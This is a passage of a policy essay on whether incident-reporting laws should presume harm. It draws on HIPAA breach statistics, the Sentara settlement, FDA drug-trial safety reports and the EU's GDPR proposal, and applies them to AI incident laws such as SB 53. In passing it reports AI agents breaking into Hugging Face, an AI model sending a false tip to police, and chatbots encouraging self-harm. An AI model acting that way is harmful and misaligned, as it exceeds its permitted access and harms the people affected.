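Ransomware is software that encrypts an organisation's files so that an attacker can demand money to unlock them. It explains almost none of the growth in small breaches, since hacking of every kind caused only 885 of them in 2024. But hacking accounts for the whole net increase in large breaches since 2015. It caused 51 large breaches in 2015, according to the HealthIT.gov brief, and 534 in 2024. Theft, loss, improper disposal and unauthorised access caused 208 in 2015, and all causes other than hacking caused 129 in 2024.

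In guidance issued in July 2016, HHS also clarified how the rule applies to ransomware. It rejected the argument that locking a file discloses nothing, reasoning that an attacker who encrypts health data has taken control of it and so has acquired it. The usual presumption therefore applies even when a hospital doesn't know whether the attacker copied its records.

The guidance came too late to explain the early growth in small breaches. It may have added some large breaches, since the number on HHS's public list rose from 269 in 2015 to 327 in 2016. But the guidance was in effect for only the second half of 2016, and the number then barely changed until 2019.

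The ransomware explanation is compatible with the presumption, because the ransomware guidance relies on the presumption. Under a rule that required reporting only when there was evidence of harm, a hospital with locked files and no evidence of copying could have stayed silent. Some of the growth in large breaches may therefore come from more attacks combined with a rule that makes organisations report them when the evidence is unclear. The counts don't show how much each contributed.

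### Contractors, enforcement and awareness

The 2013 rule also made contractors directly liable for violating HIPAA's security requirements and some of its privacy requirements, from 23 September of that year. This change fits the timing of the increase in small breaches better than ransomware does. But contractors submitted only 1,500 of the small reports in 2024, or 2%, while healthcare providers submitted 93%. The contractor figure is probably too low, because a contractor normally tells the hospital about a breach, and the hospital may then report it as its own. Still, most of the incidents that HHS describes are mistakes or snooping by the provider's own staff.

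Enforcement is harder to dismiss as an explanation. In January 2013, the month it published the new rule, HHS announced its first settlement over a breach affecting fewer than 500 patients, with the Hospice of North Idaho. A privacy officer who began reporting small breaches that year might have been reacting to the settlement. The announcement that regional offices would investigate more small breaches (HHS Office for Civil Rights, 2016) came in August 2016, after much of the increase.

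The most serious rival explanation is growing awareness of HIPAA. Patients can complain to HHS about privacy violations, and the presumption has no direct effect on whether they do, so complaints offer a rough comparison. HHS received 12,974 complaints in 2013, 2,517 more than in 2012 (HHS Office for Civil Rights, *Annual Report to Congress on HIPAA Privacy, Security, and Breach Notification Rule* compliance). The cumulative totals imply about 18,000 in 2014, and the annual number had reached 27,182 by 2020 (Dissent, 2022, *HHS OCR Issues Annual HIPAA Reports to Congress*).

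Between 2012 and 2020, complaints grew 2.6-fold and small breaches grew 3.1-fold. If small breaches had grown only as fast as complaints, there would have been about 55,100 in 2020 instead of 66,509. On that assumption, the 2013 rule and other factors specific to breach reporting added about 11,400 reports in 2020. If small breaches would otherwise have stayed at their 2012 level, the figure is about 45,300.

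The lower estimate is probably too low. Notification letters may prompt patients to complain, in which case the rule increased the number of complaints. Complaints also cover matters other than leaks, such as a hospital refusing to give patients their own records. Still, the gap between the two estimates shows how little the totals alone can establish. The 2013 package probably increased the reporting of small breaches, but it is much less certain that it tripled reporting.

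### What researchers have measured

Academic studies don't resolve this. HHS publishes individual entries only for large breaches, so researchers mostly study those, although the presumption should matter more for small ones. For example, in a 2018 paper in the medical journal *JAMA*, Thomas McCoy and Roy Perlis counted 2,149 large breaches from 2010 to 2017 and described the trend, but they did not try to estimate the effect of the rule change.

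American states offer a better comparison in principle. Some of their general data-breach laws excuse a company from notifying people if harm is unlikely, while others have no such exemption, and the states adopted their laws at different times. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti used the differences in timing to estimate that having a law, with or without the exemption, reduced identity theft from data breaches by about 6% on average.

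In *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, Aniket Kesari studied individual provisions by comparing each state's rate of identity-theft reports with that of a weighted mix of states that had not yet adopted the same provision. Requiring companies to notify a state regulator lowered the rate by about 10%. Laws without an exemption for low-risk breaches raised it by about 4%, which suggests that more notification is not always better.

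Kesari's second result has at least two possible explanations. People may have stopped paying attention to notices, as commenters warned HHS they would. Or the notices may lead people to check their accounts and report thefts they would have missed, in which case a higher rate of reports is partly a success.

Neither of the state studies isolates the effect of the burden of proof. A harm exemption can follow either a presume-harm or a harm-first rule, and a study that only compares laws with and without an exemption can't distinguish the two. A cleaner test would compare states with the same threshold but different defaults when the evidence is unclear. It would also need to count notifications, because a company's decision to report affects identity theft only indirectly.

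### The missing number

Even a perfect count of reports would leave out the incidents that organisations decided not to report. Suppose hospitals have 100,000 improper disclosures in one year and report 60% of them, then a few years later have 80,000 and report 75%. HHS receives 60,000 reports both times, although the hospitals have become more careful and more forthcoming. In the real figures, the number of reports could also have risen while the reporting rate fell.

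The totals may also include incidents that didn't have to be reported. HHS's first report to Congress counted small incidents that organisations had chosen to report even though an exception might have applied. The total can therefore rise because privacy officers are more cautious, even if the number of legally reportable breaches stays the same.

Organisations covered by HIPAA must document each waiver, but they don't have to send HHS the documents or tell it how many waivers there were. If HHS had collected a yearly count from 2009, it could have seen whether waivers fell as reports of small breaches rose after 2013. A legislature writing an AI reporting law could ask for that count from the start. Companies would have little extra work, since they would only be counting decisions they had already recorded.

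## Whether organisations judge their own incidents honestly

When a HIPAA organisation waives notification, it writes the risk assessment itself, and HHS usually doesn't see it. The presumption sets what a privacy officer has to show, but nobody checks whether she has shown it unless something prompts HHS to ask. The case of Sentara Hospitals, which operates in Virginia and North Carolina, shows how such a decision can go wrong and how HHS can find out.

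### How Sentara counted eight patients instead of 577

On 17 April 2017 somebody complained to the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) that Sentara, a hospital group, had sent them a bill with another patient's information enclosed. HHS investigated and found that Sentara had merged the billing statements of 577 patients with 16,342 mailing labels for other people, according to HHS's *Resolution Agreement* with Sentara. The statements gave patients' names, account numbers and dates of service. Sentara carried out a risk assessment and reported a breach affecting eight people.

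The health system Sentara believed it had to notify only if a statement disclosed a diagnosis, a treatment or other medical information, according to Nixon Peabody's *Health system's refusal to properly report breach to OCR* (2019). That left out 569 patients. HHS told Sentara this was wrong, but Sentara "persisted in its refusal to properly report the breach".

Thomson Reuters' *HIPAA Privacy and Breach Notification Failures Lead to $2.175 Million Settlement* points out that HIPAA also protects information about payment for care. The sensitivity of the data is one of the four factors in a risk assessment, so the lack of a diagnosis could have helped Sentara argue for a waiver, but the rule still covered the bills. The law firm Foley & Lardner describes the case a little differently, saying Sentara relied too heavily on the "low probability of compromise" standard. Clearer guidance might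 have prevented the mistake if Sentara misread the rule, but if it was too optimistic about the risk, somebody else would have had to read the assessment to catch it.

Counting eight patients instead of 577 also kept the incident below the 500-person threshold. According to Foley & Lardner, HHS automatically investigates every reported breach above that threshold and almost none below it. There is no public evidence that this was Sentara's motive, and a company trying to hide a breach would be unlikely to argue about it openly with the regulator. But people can reach a convenient conclusion without lying. If one reading of a rule spares staff from sending 569 letters and facing an investigation, they may sincerely find it persuasive. A penalty for concealment does little to prevent that kind of error, because the staff don't think they are concealing anything.

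In November 2019 Sentara agreed to pay $2.175 million, about $3,800 for each patient it left out, without admitting liability. The settlement also covered its failure to sign a required contract with its parent company, which handled patient data for the hospitals, so it is unknown how much of the money was for leaving those patients out.

The corrective plan was more unusual than the payment. For two years, whenever Sentara decided that an incident was not a breach for some or all of the data involved, it had to tell HHS within 15 days of the decision and within 60 days of learning of the incident. Each report had to describe the facts and the people involved and include any risk assessment. If HHS disagreed, Sentara had to revise the assessment and give notice of the breach. Sentara still made the first decision, but it could no longer waive reporting without telling HHS. A legislature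 could require the same of AI developers from the start.

HHS learned of the mistake only because a stranger received someone else's bill and complained. Suppose each of the 577 patients' statements reached a different wrong person, who had a 1 in 500 chance of complaining. The chance of at least one complaint would be 1 − 0.998^577, or about 68%. For a single misdirected bill it would be 0.2%. Complaints are therefore a reasonable check on large mistakes that outsiders can see, but a poor one on small mistakes. They may not help at all when an intruder copies a database, since nobody receives a misdirected bill.

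### Late notice and no notice

Several other HIPAA penalties involved organisations that reported too late. The first was against Presence Health, an Illinois hospital group that lost paper operating-room schedules listing 836 patients. It took about 100 days to tell HHS and paid $475,000 in January 2017.

Solara Medical Supplies, which sells diabetes equipment, paid much more in a December 2024 settlement with the HHS Office for Civil Rights. An intruder got into Solara employees' email between April and June 2019, and Solara reported the breach that November. It then sent 1,531 notification letters to the wrong addresses, which was a second breach. According to HHS, the office also settled in 2026 with Assured Imaging and with OSF Healthcare, which discovered ransomware in April 2021 and reported it that October.

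In December 2020, an intruder got into the system of MMG Fusion, a software company that serves healthcare providers, and reached the data of about 15 million people. MMG did not notify those patients' providers. HHS opened an investigation in March 2023 after a complaint about the unreported incident and the appearance of patient data on the dark web (HHS, 2026).

| Organisation and year of settlement | People affected | Problem with the notice | How HHS found out | Payment |
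|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence Health, 2017 | 836 | Late | The organisation's report | $475,000 |
| Sentara, 2019 | 577 | Left out 569 people after a risk assessment | A complaint | $2,175,000 |
| Solara, 2024 | 114,007 | Late | The organisation's report | $3,000,000 |
| MMG Fusion, 2026 | About 15 million | Did not notify its clients | A complaint | $10,000 |
| Assured Imaging, 2026 | 244,813 | Late to patients | The organisation's report | $375,000 |
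| OSF Healthcare, 2026 | 53,907 | Late | The organisation's report | $552,250 |

Only Sentara clearly waived notification when it should not have. MMG may never have assessed the risk, since the settlement requires it to do so now. According to HIPAA Journal, HHS will keep returning the assessment until it is satisfied, and MMG must then notify its clients, more than five years after the breach. The other four organisations accepted that they had to notify, and their own reports showed that they were late. HHS needs little investigation to punish such delays, so these penalties are weak evidence that it would catch an organisation that wrongly decided not to notify.

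The amounts are hard to compare because most of the settlements also cover poor security. Even so, MMG's payment comes to less than a tenth of a cent per person. HHS understandably took the company's finances into account, but this means that fines do little to deter companies without much money.

Penalties for late reporting can also backfire. Once an organisation has missed the deadline for reporting a large breach, reporting it means admitting a violation and facing a certain investigation, while staying silent only risks one. Unless the penalty for not reporting is much higher than the penalty for reporting late, an organisation that was only slow now has a reason to hide the breach.

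### What HHS investigates

HHS opened investigations into all 663 large breaches of 2024, but only two of the 74,299 small ones. In 2022, it opened 676 compliance reviews of all kinds. If 626 of them covered that year's large breaches, at most 50 covered its 63,966 small ones. HHS completed 785 breach investigations in 2024, and 12 of them ended in a settlement or penalty, for a total of $7.8 million. Most of the rest ended with the organisation correcting the problem.

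These figures, 100% for large breaches and near zero for small ones, are the chances that HHS investigates a breach after somebody has reported it. They don't show how likely HHS is to learn of a breach that nobody reports, which is what a hospital deciding whether to stay silent wants to know. The 100% figure may even encourage silence, since reporting a large breach guarantees an investigation and hiding it doesn't.

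Audits would give a better estimate of how often organisations wrongly waive notification. An auditor could take a random sample of hospitals, read their incident logs and count the incidents they should have reported. The HITECH Act requires HHS to audit organisations periodically, but the HHS Office for Civil Rights told Congress that it began no audits in 2024 "due to a lack of financial resources".

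That leaves mainly complaints and the press. HHS received 30,256 complaints in 2024. Of the complaints it resolved that year, it closed 62% before opening an investigation, often because the organisation was not subject to HIPAA or the complaint came too late, and resolved another 33% by giving the organisation advice. It investigated only 1,370. HHS lists 122 complaints about notice to individuals. That figure probably includes only investigated complaints, since the five most common issues add up to fewer than 2,000. HHS also opened 65 reviews because of patterns in complaints, media reports or other outside information.

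These routes sometimes work. HHS began investigating Heritage Valley Health System in 2017 after media reports of a security incident, and the company paid $950,000 in 2024. The penalty was for poor security rather than failing to notify, but the case shows that HHS can learn of an incident without the organisation's help.

### When silence pays

A hospital that compares the cost of notifying only with the expected penalty will underestimate the cost of silence. Laube and Böhme (2015) point out in *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities* (*Journal of Cybersecurity*, 2016) that a firm caught staying silent pays the cost of disclosure as well as the penalty. If disclosure costs D, the penalty is S and the chance of detection is p, then reporting costs D and silence costs p × (D + S) on average. The firm therefore reports if p is at least D / (D + S).

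Suppose disclosing a breach would cost a hospital $300,000, and a hospital caught hiding one would pay that cost plus a penalty. A hospital that cared only about money and expected a penalty the size of Sentara's would report once the chance of detection reached 300,000 / 2,475,000, or about 12%. If it expected a penalty the size of MMG's, it would stay silent unless the chance was at least 300,000 / 310,000, or about 97%.

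Laube and Böhme's model has two firms whose computer systems are connected, so a breach at one can spread to the other. Each firm decides how much to spend on security and whether to report the breaches it detects. In the plotted examples, each firm fails to detect one breach in five. A regulator audits firms at random and fines any that have an unreported breach. It also uses the reports it receives to help other firms protect themselves.

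In the model, the regulator can discover an unreported breach only through an audit. Without audits, no penalty will persuade a firm to report if disclosure costs it anything. If disclosure costs as much as the penalty, the regulator has to audit half of all firms. Laube and Böhme apply this to Germany, which had about 80,000 firms with more than 50 employees in 2012, and get more than 40,000 audits. A higher penalty would reduce that number.

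The audits Laube and Böhme describe can't distinguish a firm that hid a breach from one that never noticed it. A regulator that replaces audits with very high fines will therefore ruin some firms whose only fault was weak monitoring. They conclude that mandatory reporting is most worthwhile when disclosure costs little, firms seldom miss breaches, breaches spread easily and the regulator makes good use of what it learns. They are sceptical about the last condition, for which they found no empirical evidence.

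Their model also leaves out the waiver, because a firm in it either reports a breach it has detected or conceals it. Under HIPAA, a firm can also know about an incident and decide that it doesn't require notification. HIPAA requires firms to document these waivers, which makes an auditor's job easier. A firm that waived notification should have a risk assessment on file, while one that never noticed the breach should have nothing. If staff emails discuss a breach and there is no assessment, the auditor has good reason to suspect concealment.

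There were no audits and two investigations in 2024, so the model seems to predict that HIPAA organisations would report hardly any small breaches, but they reported 74,299. This is probably partly because small breaches cost little to disclose. If a letter and an entry in the yearly log cost $50 and the penalty is $10,000, reporting makes sense once the chance of detection passes 0.5%, and an angry patient might well be that likely to complain. Privacy officers may also follow the rule because it is their job. Both explanations are less reassuring for a large breach, where disclosure costs far more and the decision is likely to reach senior managers and lawyers.

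### Whether penalties bring in reports

Data-breach laws differ between American states, which provides some evidence. In *Estimating the size of the iceberg from its tip*, Bisogni, Asghari and van Eeten (2017) used a list of 1,502 breaches to compare the number publicly known in each state and industry in 2014 and 2015, adjusting for the number of firms. They looked for the effect of particular provisions of the laws.

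| Provision in the state's law | Change in publicly known breaches |
|---|---|
| The attorney general receives notices and publishes them | 43% more |
| Firms must also tell credit agencies | 34% more |
| Firms may waive notice if they judge harm unlikely | 21% fewer |
| The law caps the penalty for not notifying | No significant effect |
| Consumers can sue a firm that fails to notify | No significant effect |

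Bisogni and colleagues infer that firms care more about their reputation than about the legal penalty. That may be right, but the results support it less than they appear to. Every state in the study could penalise a firm for not notifying, so the comparison tests the effects of penalty caps and private lawsuits, not whether penalties work at all. Part of the 43% would also be expected even if firms reported no more often than before, because a breach is more likely to get onto a public list when an official publishes it.

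The 21% is the closest thing to a measure of how much firms use waivers, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 35%. It doesn't show that the waivers were dishonest, because the laws allowed firms to stay silent about harmless breaches, and many of these may have been harmless. To find out, someone would have to compare the firms' assessments with what later happened to the data. The study also assigns each breach to the state where the company is headquartered, although the duty to notify depends on where the customers live.

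### Penalties and whistleblowers in the AI laws

SB 53's cap of $1 million per violation, and the $3 million that New York and Illinois allow for repeat violations, are small sums for a frontier developer. Suppose that disclosing an incident would cost a developer $5 million in delayed releases and lost customers, and that a developer caught hiding it would lose the same amount and also pay the penalty. Reporting is then cheaper only if the chance of detection is above 83% with a $1 million penalty, or 63% with a $3 million penalty.

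Representative Moran's federal bill, with penalties of up to $2 million a day, would do more. An organisation that stayed silent for 30 days could face up to $60 million in penalties, and about an 8% chance of detection would be enough.

But a developer caught hiding an incident would lose more than the fine. If the scandal also cost it $20 million in business, the 83% would fall to about 19%. A reporting law with a low cap on fines can therefore still work, provided that someone is likely to discover hidden incidents.

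Detection is harder under AI laws than under HIPAA, because an incident inside a laboratory may not affect any outsider who could complain. Some incidents do have outside victims, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Illinois will also have independent audits from 2028, which are closer to what Laube and Böhme had in mind, although an annual audit could find an incident months after it happened. For most internal incidents, an employee is the most likely source of information.

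SB 53 protects any employee who, with reasonable cause, tells the authorities that the developer failed to file a required incident report, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, update the employee monthly on their response to the concern, and inform the board quarterly. As a useful side effect, LawAI notes, a developer has a reason to tell staff when it has filed a report, so that staff don't go to the Attorney General unnecessarily.

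California's whistleblower protection excludes contractors. New York's general whistleblower law covers them, and it also lets people report a substantial danger to the public even if nobody has broken the law. California's protection has other gaps too. The state fine for retaliating against a whistleblower is at most $10,000, which is small for a large developer. The employee can also sue for damages, and SB 53 reverses the burden of proof in such a suit, so the developer has to justify how it treated the employee. California doesn't make a developer justify its decision to leave an incident unreported.

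The harm requirement also weakens whistleblower protection. A developer need not report a stolen model until somebody is hurt, so an employee who reveals the theft before then can't claim to be exposing a failure to file a required report. SB 53 separately protects employees who warn of catastrophic risk, but only if their work involves managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and it isn't clear which employees that covers. They must also have reasonable cause to believe the danger meets the law's high threshold for a catastrophe. LawAI expects the difficulty of judging this to discourage people from coming forward.

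A presume-harm rule would make violations easier for employees to report. An engineer who knows about a stolen model may not know what the thieves will do with it, but she can find out whether the company has notified the regulator or written a risk assessment. If it has done neither, it has broken the rule, and she can report that without predicting a catastrophe. Her case would be weaker if the company had written an assessment that was wrong, as Sentara did, because she would have to dispute its judgement rather than point to a missing document.

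## Whether too many reports would hide the important ones

The usual practical objection to presuming harm is that organisations would report too much. A company that has to report every incident it can't show to be harmless will report many harmless ones, and the officials reading those reports may miss an important one. The US Food and Drug Administration has had this problem with drug trials for well over a decade, and its staff have counted how many of the reports were useful.

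### The rule the FDA did not adopt

Under the current rule, in eCFR's *IND safety reporting*, a company that tests a new drug on patients must send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) an expedited report of any reaction that meets three criteria. The reaction must be serious, it must be unexpected, meaning that the company's brochure for trial doctors doesn't already list it, and there must be a "reasonable possibility" that the drug caused it. The company has 15 days to report, or 7 if the reaction was fatal or life-threatening. It must also send the report to every doctor running a trial of the drug.

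The difficult criterion is whether the drug caused the problem, because many people in drug trials are already old or ill. *New FDA Regulation to Improve Safety Reporting in Clinical Trials* (Sherman, Woodcock and Norden, 2011) gives the example of a single heart attack in a trial of elderly patients. Nobody can tell from one case whether the drug was responsible. The FDA's older regulations had no clear threshold, and companies often reported such cases anyway.

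In 2003 the FDA proposed defining a "reasonable possibility" that a drug caused a reaction to mean that the link "cannot be ruled out". Companies would have had to report a reaction unless they could rule out the drug, so the rule in effect presumed harm. Nearly all the commenters opposed the definition, according to FDA's *Investigational New Drug Safety Reporting Requirements for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2010). They argued that nobody can ever completely rule out a drug, so companies would report almost every serious and unexpected event. Investigating each one would also mean finding out which patients had received the drug and which the placebo, which can ruin a trial. Three comments supported the definition as a cautious approach. The FDA dropped it, and its final rule of 2010 requires a report "only if there is evidence to suggest a causal relationship".

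The new rule mainly explained what counts as evidence that a drug caused harm. It was not a clean switch from a presume-harm rule to a harm-first rule, because the FDA never adopted the 2003 wording and stated in 2010 that its basis for judging cause had not changed. One case of Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a severe skin reaction that drugs often cause, is enough evidence. One ruptured tendon can also be enough, since it is rare in most patients. Heart attacks in elderly patients count only if the company compares the groups in its trial and finds more heart attacks among those who took the drug.

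The rule also moved the judgement from trial doctors to the drug company, which has more information. Doctors used to tell the company only about events they thought the drug had probably caused. Now they must tell it about every serious event, and the company decides which ones go to the FDA. A doctor may see one heart attack, while the company can see all of them. Something similar might suit AI, because a hospital may see one strange answer from a system, while the developer can compare cases across hundreds of customers.

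### Twenty-two useful reports out of 160

*The Majority of Expedited Investigational New Drug Safety Reports Are Uninformative* (2016), a study by FDA officials, found that the agency's cancer-drug office received an average of 17,686 expedited reports a year from 2006 to 2014. The officials took a random sample of 160 reports from 2015 and judged only 22 of them, or 14%, to be informative. They also found that the number of reports per drug under study rose slightly after the 2010 rule, although Sherman and colleagues at the FDA had expected the rule to reduce the number of reports.

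With a sample of that size, the true share could plausibly be from about 9% to 20%. If it was 14% and the volume stayed about the same, the office received roughly 70 reports every working day, about 10 of them worth having.

According to *Drug Safety Reports Still Uninformative, FDA Officials Say* (Mezher, 2016), only 38 of the 160 reports in the sample met all three of the FDA's criteria. Of those, 16 described events that the officials thought companies should have anticipated, leaving 22. Of the whole sample, 54% concerned reactions that the company's own documents already listed.

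This is good evidence that a reporting system can fill up with useless reports, but weaker evidence against presuming harm, because the rule in force in 2015 already required evidence of a causal link. A company can also check whether a reaction is in its own brochure without resolving what caused it, so changing the burden of proof would do nothing about that 54%.

The officials blamed liability, differences between countries' rules, and unclear thresholds for reporting patterns across many patients. In WCG's *A Fresh Perspective from the FDA on the Final IND Safety Reporting* (2022), Robert Temple, a senior FDA official, suggested that "anxiety over not reporting something" was part of the cause, though he did not think it was the main one. The anxiety is reasonable, because a company that leaves out an important report may face a lawsuit or a penalty, whereas a useless report takes some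 staff time. Jonathan Jarow, who led the 2016 review with Sean Khozin, complained that companies "pull the fire alarm" too often, according to Pink Sheet's *Industry Needs To Submit Fewer Safety Reports, US FDA Official Says*.

A presume-harm rule would probably make over-reporting worse, since it gives a nervous company a legal reason to report as well as a psychological one. But the drug figures suggest that a harm-first rule would not eliminate it. In December 2025, the FDA was still publishing final guidance that aims to reduce over-reporting (FDA's *Sponsor Responsibilities* (2025)), according to RQA's *Sponsor responsibilities* (2025), a professional association's summary.

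The review also measured how many reports were useless, not how many dangers the FDA missed because of them. The review warns that the volume of reports "can compromise detection of valid safety signals". That is plausible, but the 14% figure doesn't show how often it happens.

### Europe's proposal to raise the threshold

European legislators are trying to reduce the number of data-breach reports under the GDPR by changing the reporting threshold. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed requiring a report only where a high risk is likely. The member states agreed on their own version on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), and *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes what it would change.

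| | GDPR today | Commission proposal | Member states' position |
|---|---|---|---|
| When a company must tell the regulator | Unless a risk is unlikely | If a high risk is likely | If a high risk is likely |
| Deadline | 72 hours | 96 hours | 96 hours |
| Where it sends the report | The data-protection authority | One entry point for the whole EU | One entry point in each country |

The Commission's main reason is cost. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Commission presented the package as saving €5 billion by 2029, but the package also covers cookies, data sharing and AI, so it is unclear how much of the saving would come from breach reports. Authorities do receive many of these reports. The law firm DLA Piper counted an average of 363 a day across Europe in the year to January 2025, or more than 130,000 in total. Split equally among some thirty national authorities,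 that would be about 12 a day each, although the larger countries receive far more.

The shared entry point and the higher threshold would both save companies work, but only the threshold would reduce what regulators learn. A company hit by one intrusion may currently have to report it separately under the GDPR, the EU's cybersecurity directive and other laws. The shared entry point would replace those duplicate reports with a single form. The higher threshold would exempt incidents that the regulator would not otherwise hear about.

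It would also reverse the burden of proof, so a company that found an intruder but had no logs could stay silent. If the same threshold governed notices to regulators and to customers, the regulator would hear mainly about breaches the company already accepted were serious, and would have few chances to overrule the company's judgment.

Critics have mostly focused on other parts of the package. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), Tomas Rudl of the German site netzpolitik.org objects mainly to weaker data protection and the use of personal data to train AI. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the member states' position, but Germany's main complaint was about trade secrets. The lawyer Josep Jover comes closer to the problem in Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026), warning against confusing less bureaucracy with fewer safeguards.

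None of this is law yet. Negotiations will begin once the European Parliament agrees on its position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026), and Cornelißen expects that in February 2027.

### Patients, investors and officials

The harm done by an unnecessary report depends heavily on who receives it. People who get a breach letter every month may stop opening them, and a government can't solve that by hiring more staff, as it could if the reports went to an agency. Suppose someone receives two notices a year and acts on both, but acts on only 20% of them once she receives twenty. She acts on twice as many notices as before, but now has an 80% chance of ignoring the one about her stolen medical records.

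There is little direct evidence that too many reports lead people to overlook the important ones. Aniket Kesari found more identity-theft reports in states without a low-risk exemption, but the difference may have another cause. Still, the reasoning is strong enough to justify a higher threshold for telling the public than for telling a regulator.

Investors can also misread an early report. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires companies to disclose material cybersecurity incidents under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K. In early 2024, several companies, including Microsoft, used that item before they had decided whether their incidents were material. Erik Gerding, who then ran the SEC's corporate disclosure division, objected in a statement that May because he was concerned that investors would mistake minor incidents for material ones, and eventually material incidents for minor ones.

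Gerding still encouraged companies to disclose incidents they had not yet judged material or immaterial, but under another heading, Item 8.01, and to file again under Item 1.05 if they later found the incident material. An AI reporting form could separate reports in the same way with a box for "harm not yet known". Under a presume-harm rule, many reports would belong in that box, and a regulator who mixed them with confirmed injuries would misjudge how much harm had occurred.

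A short confidential report to a regulator mainly takes time. If five AI developers each reported 300 minor breaches of test rules a month, the regulator would receive 18,000 reports a year, close to the number the FDA's cancer-drug office received. At ten minutes each, officials would spend 3,000 hours a year reviewing them, or roughly two full-time jobs. A regulator of frontier AI could staff that. HHS handles about four times as many small-breach reports by processing them separately from the large ones.

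Drug reports take more time to handle partly because so many people receive them. If a drug has 100 trial sites, one useless report goes to the FDA and 100 doctors, many of whom will pass it on to an ethics board. If each doctor spends ten minutes on it, the report takes about 17 hours of their time. An AI law that sent every report to every developer would have the same problem.

Reporting also burdens companies, especially small organisations. *Walking the tightrope of justifiable decision‑making*, a study of safety reporting in clinical trials, warns that extra reporting can stop a poorly funded academic trial from finishing on time, or at all. A frontier developer can handle the extra work, but a clinic that uses an AI scheduling tool may not be able to. This is a reason to limit a broad duty to large developers or to give smaller organisations a much shorter form.

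### How many an overloaded reader can miss

Even if a regulator can afford the staff to read every report, tired readers may overlook important ones. But under a narrow reporting duty, some important incidents never reach the regulator. The risk of overlooked reports therefore justifies a narrow duty only if overloaded readers would miss more important incidents than the narrow duty would leave unreported.

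Suppose that a narrow duty brings in 60% of the important incidents, and that officials with few reports to read recognise 95% of those. They would find 57% of all the important incidents. If a broad duty brings in every important incident, officials would find more under it as long as they still recognise more than 57% of them despite the heavier workload. In general, the broad duty does better when the share that busy officials recognise is greater than the share reported under the narrow duty multiplied by the share of those that less busy officials recognise.

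Both sides of this comparison are hard to measure, but s is probably low for the American state laws on frontier AI, because most of their definitions exclude a stolen model that has not yet hurt anybody, however important the theft is. For drug trials s may be much higher, since a company that compares all its patients will usually notice a real pattern and have to report it. Many reports of single cases then add little, so it is more reasonable for the FDA to want fewer reports than it would be for California's emergency office.

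The regulator also needs to know how much the systems are used. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026) points out that a raw count of AI incidents combines how willing people are to report, how widely they use the systems, and how often each use does harm. If reports double while use triples, the systems may have become safer. A form with a field for the number of agent tests the developer ran that month would let an official check whether reports were rising faster than testing.

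### Sorting reports with AI

AI might make the reports easier to read through. Mengesha and colleagues tried a version of this with public databases of AI incidents, drawn mostly from news stories. Their script gives a language model a precise question and a set of incident reports. The model picks out the reports that match fully or partly and estimates how many cases of harm each one describes.

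The researchers asked about chatbots that encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in conversations with American users who had asked for support. The model found two full matches for 2024, both individual suicides, and twelve for 2025. The researchers found that the twelve included six individual cases, three reports of safety tests, and three broader accounts, one of which drew on a statement by OpenAI about its users.

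The model estimated that those twelve reports involved between 10,014 and 110,025 cases of harm. Almost all of those cases must come from the broader accounts, since six individuals can't account for ten thousand. The model did find a handful of relevant reports in a large collection, but an official who sorted by its estimates alone would have known only that the harm was large, so someone still had to read all twelve.

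This does not yet show that a model could find the one dangerous report among 18,000 confidential ones. News stories tend to describe harm that journalists already consider important, while a company's report on an uncertain incident may be brief, technical and written to sound unremarkable. A fair test would mix old reports whose outcomes investigators now know with routine ones, and measure how many of the serious cases the model ranks near the top. The FDA's sample of 160 would be a reasonable start, because officials have already classified it.

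Some of the sorting looks easy, though. Software could check whether a reaction is in a brochure by comparing two documents, and doing this before the company filed could have removed about half of the FDA's sample. But companies may also use AI to write reports. If a report takes a minute to produce, a company worried about leaving something out has even less reason to limit what it files, and the regulator's sorting tools will have to improve to handle the extra reports.

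### Reports that lawyers have edited

A regulator can also receive many reports and learn little from them. Hoefer describes the legal risk that candid reports create for AI companies. Such a report may explain what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. Other developers could use these details to prevent another incident, but a plaintiff or prosecutor could use them as evidence against the company.

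An honest list of dates can embarrass the company that reports it. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. The company noticed in late September and told the police in early October. The police then criticised the delay of about two months, which was clear from Anthropic's own account.

Evidence from medicine suggests that this kind of fear keeps people from reporting. *Barriers to Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting Among Physicians, Nurses, and Pharmacists*, a review of earlier studies, found worries about blame, legal consequences or confidentiality in 13 of 18 studies from high-income countries and 17 of 26 from poorer ones. These counts don't show how many reports fear prevented. All 44 studies also found that staff knew too little about reporting, so legal protection alone would not have solved the problem.

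Legal risk seems to have the opposite effect on drug companies, since FDA officials listed liability among the reasons for too many reports. Both findings can be true because a nurse who stays silent about a reaction may never hear of it again, while a company that fails to file a compulsory report gives a future plaintiff an argument. The company's safest course is to file and admit as little as possible, so liability can increase the number of reports and make each one less useful.

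Legislatures can reduce the risk of reporting frankly in several ways, some much stronger than others. The weakest protection is a statement that a report is not an admission, which the drug-trial rule includes. Confidentiality like SB 53's goes further by keeping the report from journalists and competitors, though not necessarily from a court.

The strongest protection stops litigants from using the report at all. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 bars courts from receiving a required incident report as evidence, along with documents created solely to prepare it. An injured person can still use the company's ordinary logs and emails to prove what happened. This seems a good model for AI, because companies can explain an incident to regulators without having the explanation used against them in court, and victims can still get the evidence they need.

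A safe harbour can also reduce penalties for companies that report early, and GovAI recommends trying such arrangements on a small scale first. The danger is that a company will confess to something serious to escape punishment for it. A legislature could limit the protection to late discovery and honest mistakes that a report reveals, and deny it to a company that knew about the incident for months or left out important facts.

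This kind of legal protection does the least harm when it covers the reports that a presume-harm rule would add. Nobody knows whether those incidents hurt anyone, so there is usually no victim waiting to sue, and shielding the reports takes little away from anybody. If an injury comes to light a year later, the victim still has the logs, which may be better because the regulator told the company to keep them.

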